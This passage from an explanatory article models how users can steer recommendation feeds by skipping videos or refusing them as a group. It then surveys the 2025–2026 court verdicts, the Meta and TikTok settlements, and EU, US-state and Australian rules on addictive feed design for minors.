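In the example, she has to look 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 videos ahead. If the tempting video were worth 9.5 instead of 8, she would have to look 20 ahead. People who like both kinds almost equally therefore have to look furthest ahead, though they also lose the least by giving in. In the model, someone who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps accepting the tempting videos.

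A button can reduce the burden, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. The annoyance is useful because people who love tempting videos have no reason to put up with it, so a press gives the algorithm reliable information. The user can also keep watching some tempting videos without misleading the algorithm. If a press reduces her utility by 1, and tempting videos keep her watching for twice as long as useful ones, she needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5. But this works only if the algorithm takes the button into account, which Mozilla's test put in doubt.

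The model, which Shirali did not test on people, assumes that users know what each kind of video is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. A real feed may need many skips before it changes, in which case people would have to plan further ahead.

The model treats a user whose goals change as a new user. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works and finds her favourite singer distracting. In the evening, she may want to hear that singer for hours. She has to signal what she wants again in each session, because even a feed that had perfectly learned her taste for work would serve her badly in the evening.

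### Refusing together

The first video the algorithm shows a user depends on how everyone else behaves, so users might do better by acting as a group. Suppose that tempting videos hold people for two minutes and useful ones for one, and that the algorithm looks only one video ahead. A group of users agrees to refuse all tempting videos, while everyone else watches whatever appears. When the algorithm can't tell who a user is, a useful video yields one minute of viewing for certain, while a tempting one yields two minutes from an outsider and none from a group member.

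In Shirali's model, the useful video therefore becomes the better choice once more than half of all users belong to the group. If the group grows from 49% to 51% of users, its members get useful videos from the start instead of having to skip another video first each time.

Users outside the group could respond by refusing useful videos. The algorithm would then return to recommending tempting ones unless the group made up more than two-thirds of users. Collective action in this model can become a contest between people with different tastes, in which the winners choose the default for everyone.

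Organising half of YouTube's users would be very hard. But a real feed already has some data on most people, so a smaller group might succeed if its members were similar enough for the software to treat them alike.

Some people already coordinate on real platforms, often to harm others, for example by reporting an opponent's posts together. Cunningham and colleagues say that some companies limit how much such signals count and have explored scoring users' trustworthiness to identify organised campaigns. These defences could also weaken a group that only wanted better videos, because harmful and harmless campaigns both involve many accounts doing the same thing at once. People who agree to stay off a platform together, like the families who delay smartphones, avoid this problem because their plan doesn't depend on how the company interprets their clicks.

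## What have courts and legislators required?

In 2026, American juries, judges and state attorneys general tried to make platform companies change their feeds, nearly always to protect users under 18. The European Union and Australia have relied more on legislation.

In the United States, the first obstacle to suing a platform is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. Someone harmed by a video generally can't sue the platform for carrying it, so lawyers have sued over the design of the apps instead.

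### The Los Angeles verdict

The case in which Zuckerberg had to explain his old email about time targets was the first of these to reach a jury. The plaintiff, whom the court identified as KGM or Kaley, said that her childhood addiction to Instagram and YouTube had worsened her mental health. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, her lawyers blamed endless scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications.

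In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), the jury decided that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the only cause. The verdict is therefore compatible with Meta's statement that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". It is also compatible with the small average effects researchers have found, because the jury judged what happened to one person.

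Meta's 70% share of the $6 million is $4.2 million, which the company takes in about every nine minutes. The verdict matters more for its possible effect on other pending cases. In June, Legal Reader counted more than 3,300 in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. If every case ended in the same award, the total would be about $34 billion, though many plaintiffs may lose, and some are school districts or governments with different claims.

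Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later, as AP (2026) reported. No court had ruled on either appeal by early November.

No other young person's case has reached a verdict since. In the next case, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled before the August trial date, and the plaintiff dropped her claims against Meta. Two more teenagers' claims were due to be tried together in November, but all four companies settled, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). Settling also kept executives from testifying at trial and internal documents out of public view.

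School districts that sued social media companies have had mixed results. The companies paid a combined $27 million to settle the first district's case, in Kentucky. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive the negligence and nuisance claims of four other districts, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports.

### New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The New Mexico jury was deciding whether Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and enabled the sexual exploitation of children. News reports often pair the two verdicts, but neither of the New Mexico claims depends on whether anyone overused a feed.

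A judge later added $567 million to pay for remedies, according to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026). Stocktonia, a local news site, reports that the court also limited minors to 90 hours of use a month, or about three hours a day. Meta has said it will appeal the jury's verdict. In October, another New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a separate case about data privacy and hate speech.

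### The trial that ended in its second week

In a trial that opened in Oakland on 18 August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and lied about the risks. The trial also covered claims by 29 states that Meta had illegally collected data about children under 13. According to Reuters' *Meta, 29 states head to court in biggest test yet of youth social media litigation* (2026), the four states wanted the judge to order an end to infinite scroll, and Meta said the damages could reach $1.4 trillion, nearly the company's market value.

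NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off in federal court* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, agreed that some teenagers struggle to manage their time on social media. He argued that the states had taken documents out of context and were punishing the company for its efforts to improve.

Meta settled on 26 August, the day after Mosseri testified and before Zuckerberg was due to. The judge approved the agreement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay at least about $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms. Reported totals range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, partly because some include a separate deal with Texas. A year's share of the guaranteed money is less than 2% of Meta's quarterly revenue.

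The table shows what changes for users under 18. It draws on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and on a summary by EPIC, a privacy group.

| Feature | Default setting | Who can change it | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours | A parent | One hour |
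| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Personalised feed | On | The teenager, or a parent | No change |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager, or a parent | No change |
| Infinite scroll | On | Nobody | No change |

Meta must also silence most notifications at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and give an independent auditor access to its information.

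The upper rows will probably matter far more than the lower ones, because few people change a default. The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) reports that the states produced an internal document at the trial showing that 1.8% of teenagers used "Take a Break", a reminder to close Instagram that Mosseri had promoted in public. If as few teenagers switch to the chronological feed, about 98% will keep the ranked one. Parents can require the chronological feed, but only if they know about it.

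The time limit and the night-time block in Meta's settlement last five years, and the other terms last ten, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). If Meta's rivals sign, the time limit and the block will also last ten years. The terms protect only teenagers in the states and territories that signed, and Ανατολή's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, names New Mexico and Florida as states that did not.

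### Paying for rivals to join

There is a good argument for binding every platform at once. Adults whom researchers paid to leave Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and a teenager who reaches Meta's limit can open TikTok. A teenager also misses less by logging off if her friends have to log off too. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the plan's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead", though Meta also has an obvious commercial reason to want its competitors bound.

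The settlement pursues this goal through a conditional $5 billion payment. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes it as a bounty that a corporation pays state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent for it.

TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama in September. The state gets $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok, so about 61% of the money depends on what other states do. This gives Alabama a financial interest in persuading other states to settle, even if a trial would get their residents better terms.

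Some states are still suing TikTok. Rhode Island filed a case on 23 November over design that it says drives compulsive use by children, and New York has added a claim about A/B testing to its own case. *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features on teens* (Carville and Mekelburg) reports that New York accuses TikTok of withholding a new safety feature from 10% of its American users in 2021, about 15 million people, to see whether the feature reduced the time people spent on the app. One of those users was a teenager who died by suicide. TikTok denies that its tests make the app less safe for the users involved.

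This claim creates a problem for reformers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to withhold design changes from some users for at least a year, because nobody can otherwise tell whether a change helps. If courts treat every such test of a safety feature as an injury to the people who don't get it, companies will have a reason to release features untested. A court could distinguish a test of whether a feature protects people from a test of how much it reduces time spent on the platform, but one experiment can measure both.

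### Europe's rules for recommender systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main law on recommendation feeds that covers adults as well as minors. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some count more than others, and how users can change them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. These larger platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks from their design, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being.

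A feed without profiling might show the newest posts from accounts the user follows, or whatever is popular in the user's country. The law doesn't require companies to make this feed the default. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta made its unprofiled feed hard to find and kept returning people to the profiled one. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled feed easy to reach and to remember the user's choice. Meta said it would appeal.

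The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, has used the duty to reduce risks to challenge how platforms are designed. In 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded adults for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. On 6 February 2026, the Commission published a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app also broke the law, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do to children and vulnerable adults, and had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It also said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

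The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. These changes would go much further than Meta's American settlement, but the finding is preliminary and does not oblige TikTok to make them. TikTok rejected the finding and has the right to see the evidence and reply. The Commission can then accept binding commitments or rule against the company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

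The Commission also plans to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. This consumer law would deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces more directly. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a text before it could become law, which usually takes more than a year.

### New York, California and Australia

New York and California have each passed a law against what they call "addictive feeds" for minors. Both laws define such a feed mainly by its use of data about the user to choose posts, so a feed can qualify without anyone being addicted to it. A platform may still show children a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, but it needs a parent's consent to personalise the feed. Both laws also restrict notifications at night.

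New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act in 2024, but the law takes effect only 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for enforcing it. She published a draft in September 2025. Much of the difficulty is in deciding how a company should verify that a user is at least 18.

The court fight over California's law has lasted longer. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court let most of the law take effect while the trade group NetChoice continued its challenge, according to *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025). The court reasoned that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each company runs it, so each company would have to bring that challenge itself. Meta sued two months later (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). As passed, the law also requires platforms to check users' ages from January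 2027.

Australia restricts who can hold an account rather than how feeds work. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts, even with a parent's permission, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Australia's online safety regulator said in January 2026 that companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Reddit and a campaign group have challenged the law in the country's High Court. Mondaq lists Brazil, Spain, the UK, Malaysia, Canada and France among the countries that have since moved to restrict children's access to social media.

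The number of closed accounts doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, since some had several accounts and others may have opened new ones under a false age. Children can also watch many videos without logging in, and any parental controls attached to their accounts then no longer apply.

### Can a court judge a feed apart from its posts?

Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's claim that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. Nobody would get addicted to an endless feed of blank posts. Critics of the verdict say that if the posts held her attention, a verdict against the "design" punishes Meta for showing them, and a cautious company will respond by removing lawful posts that teenagers find absorbing. Some of those posts may help a teenager who has nobody to talk to.

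Kuhl replied that Section 230 doesn't cover a company's design choices and that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley regardless of the posts it contained, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. In August, the Ninth Circuit declined to hear an early appeal by Meta in the federal cases. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court said Section 230 can provide a defence against liability but doesn't protect a company from being sued at all. The ruling leaves open for later appeals whether Section 230 shields Meta from liability in these cases.

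An A/B test can separate the effect of a feed's design from the effect of its content. Suppose two groups of teenagers get the same videos in the same order, but one group has autoplay and the other has to tap for each video. If the autoplay group watches for an hour longer, the extra hour comes from the design. The videos still matter, since teenagers wouldn't keep watching boring ones. The same reasoning applies to notifications, infinite scroll and a block at midnight.

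Rules about how a feed ranks posts raise free speech questions because they change which posts people see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it selects other people's posts for a feed according to its own standards, and that the First Amendment protects this. The court left open whether the protection extends to feeds that respond only to how users behave. This gives companies an incentive to apply their own standards, since a company that ranks by predicted clicks alone has a weaker free speech claim than one that demotes clickbait because it thinks clickbait is bad.

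The Ninth Circuit blocked the part of California's law that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because it regulated what a platform could say. Meta has agreed to hide likes in its settlement with the states. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?*, reports the wider complaint that the states won concessions that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny as laws or court orders. Supporters answer that Meta agreed to these concessions, though it did so while facing a trial that it said could cost it $1.4 trillion.

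Critics also dispute that people can be addicted to social media. The main American psychiatric manual doesn't list social media addiction as a disorder. The Los Angeles court let jurors hear expert testimony on addiction, but jurors can't settle a scientific question. Much of the case for regulating design doesn't depend on showing that users are addicted. A state could restrict notifications at three in the morning because children need sleep, whether or not any of them meets a clinical definition of addiction.

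### Children's limits and adults' goals

The new measures are most likely to help children who use these apps heavily or late at night. A two-hour limit will affect a teenager who scrolls Instagram for five hours a day, as long as Meta knows her age and she doesn't move to another app, but not one who uses it for 45 minutes. Nobody has yet shown that the limits improve teenagers' health. The auditor is supposed to check whether they work.

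A time limit also applies equally to two hours of guitar lessons and two hours of clips that a teenager wishes she had skipped. It is based on her parents' or the state's idea of her interests, which may be reasonable when she is 13 but is harder to defend just before she turns 18.

Adults get much less protection, since the settlement's limits and the New York and California laws apply only to users under 18. The checks needed to find those younger users may also require adults to prove their age, perhaps with a face scan or an identity document. In Europe, adults can at least refuse profiling. When researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, people spent less time on the platforms but saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Refusing profiling doesn't let users tell the feed about their own goals, such as learning the piano, and none of these laws requires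 platforms to ask about them.

Meta's finances help explain the difference. Teenagers account for a tiny share of Instagram's revenue, so limiting their time costs the company little directly, while limiting adults' time would cost it far more. Yet Meta now has to build a daily limit that a user can't dismiss with a tap, and it could offer the same tool to any adult who asks for it. In the phone experiment, people who could set their own limits reduced their use. A law requiring platforms to offer such a tool would not restrict anyone's posts, and each adult would decide whether to switch it on.
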